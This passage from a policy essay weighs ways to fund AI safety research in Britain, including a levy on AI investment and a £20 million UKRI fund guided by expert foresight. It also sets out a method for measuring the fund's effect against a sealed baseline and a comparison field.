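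Governments could also make companies pay. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025 would have raised about $286 million, nearly three times the combined yearly budgets of the British, American and Canadian institutes. Only the American government could impose it, and the current administration prefers light regulation. A requirement that companies spend a fixed share on safety themselves would be easier to evade, because they could count alignment work they already do to please customers. A duty to publish safety research and test results would add little new work but would let outsiders use company research that public grants cannot fund. Britain has taken a small step in this direction by looking at how companies might report near misses involving AI.

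Compared with these methods, foresight is a weak way to increase the budget and has almost no effect on what happens inside companies. It is better suited to dividing a fixed sum between topics, because it is cheap and the officials in charge may not know the subject well.

### A design for Britain

Britain could test foresight in that limited role in 2027. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, once the sponsoring minister for Cyber Trust, became prime minister and broke up the science department. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Jonathan Reynolds took the business and science brief (Times Higher Education, *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed*, 2026), so the budgets of UKRI and the institute now fall under different departments.

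UKRI's chief executive should hold the fund and sign off every call. The institute knows the subject and has run a large grant competition, but it already spends most of its money on AI safety. If it moved £20 million a year from its own staff to outside grants, different people would do the research and the national total for AI safety would stay the same. To shift the portfolio, the money has to come from a body that would otherwise have spent it on something else. UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI averages £400 million a year, so £20 million would be 5 per cent of its annual AI spending. The institute should advise on topics and help grant-holders get access to models.

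Before any expert meets, Reynolds would instruct UKRI in writing to set aside £20 million a year for three years, so nobody could later credit the experts with having raised that sum. There may be room for this, because some of the £1.6 billion was for work on behalf of the old science department, and the UK government warned that this part could change. Reserving the money early is also sensible because budgets are tightening. Coe's *The Budget* (2026) reports that the government has cut departments' capital budgets, which include research, by 2 per cent for the three years to 2030, partly to pay for defence. MPs were already complaining in August that the reorganisation had left science plans unconfirmed, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

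The next spending review is due in 2027, and PoliticsHome's *Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review* (2026) suggests that it will be a hard one, so conditions look more like Britain's in 1995 than Ireland's in 1999. The experts would have to finish before departments sent their bids to the Treasury. Sweden's experts finished too late. If bids were due in early summer, there would be about four months, enough for two rounds of questions and a workshop if the organisers started from existing lists, such as the 105 topics in the O'Brien survey. For each topic, the experts should estimate what an extra £5 million would achieve, because Treasury officials paid attention to flooding when they had figures. People who could apply for the money should score separately from people who could not.

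Before the experts began, officials at UKRI and the institute would write down how they would divide the £20 million without any exercise, and deposit the sealed list with the National Audit Office. None of the older exercises had such a direct record of what would probably have happened anyway.

UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* gives totals for each year from 2025–26 to 2029–30, but someone would still have to identify the safety grants. To set a baseline, two people working separately should read the plans of UKRI's AI projects and mark those on alignment, model evaluation, interpretability or robustness, whatever the applicants called them. In 2030 the same people should repeat the count, with old and new grants mixed together and the dates removed.

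Edge computing, which means running AI on devices such as phones and sensors instead of in data centres, would be a reasonable comparison field. UKRI's AI strategy names it alongside explainable AI, so a general rise in AI funding should benefit both. Quantum technology would be a poor choice because UKRI has already planned a large increase for it. The evaluators should name the field at the start so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards. A single field cannot give much statistical confidence, and if researchers left edge computing to work on safety, the comparison would exaggerate the effect.

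Suppose that spending on edge computing grew by a fifth and the counts came out like this:

| Safety grants | Yearly sum |
|---|---|
| Counted in 2026–27 | £15 million |
| Counted in 2029–30 | £40 million |
| Expected in 2029–30 at edge computing's rate of growth | £18 million |
| Older work under a new description | £6 million |
| Additional safety research (40 − 18 − 6) | £16 million |

The reserved fund would then have bought £16 million of additional safety research a year for its £20 million. But a minister could have reserved the same money without consulting anyone, so the exercise can be credited only with changing the topics. If the sealed list had already allocated £15 million to the topics the experts later chose, the experts redirected at most £5 million a year.

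*Developing the capacity to assess the impact of foresight* (Johnston, 2012) draws on more than 100 foresight projects and sorts their effects into four kinds: raising awareness, informing policy, helping people deal with uncertainty, and influencing decisions such as investment. The evaluators could record all four, but here only a change in investment should count as success. Even a £5 million shift in investment could be worthwhile, since the Cognitive Systems project cost only £355,000 in the early 2000s. If the experts' and officials' lists were almost identical, UKRI could skip the experts next time and publish the officials' list for comment.
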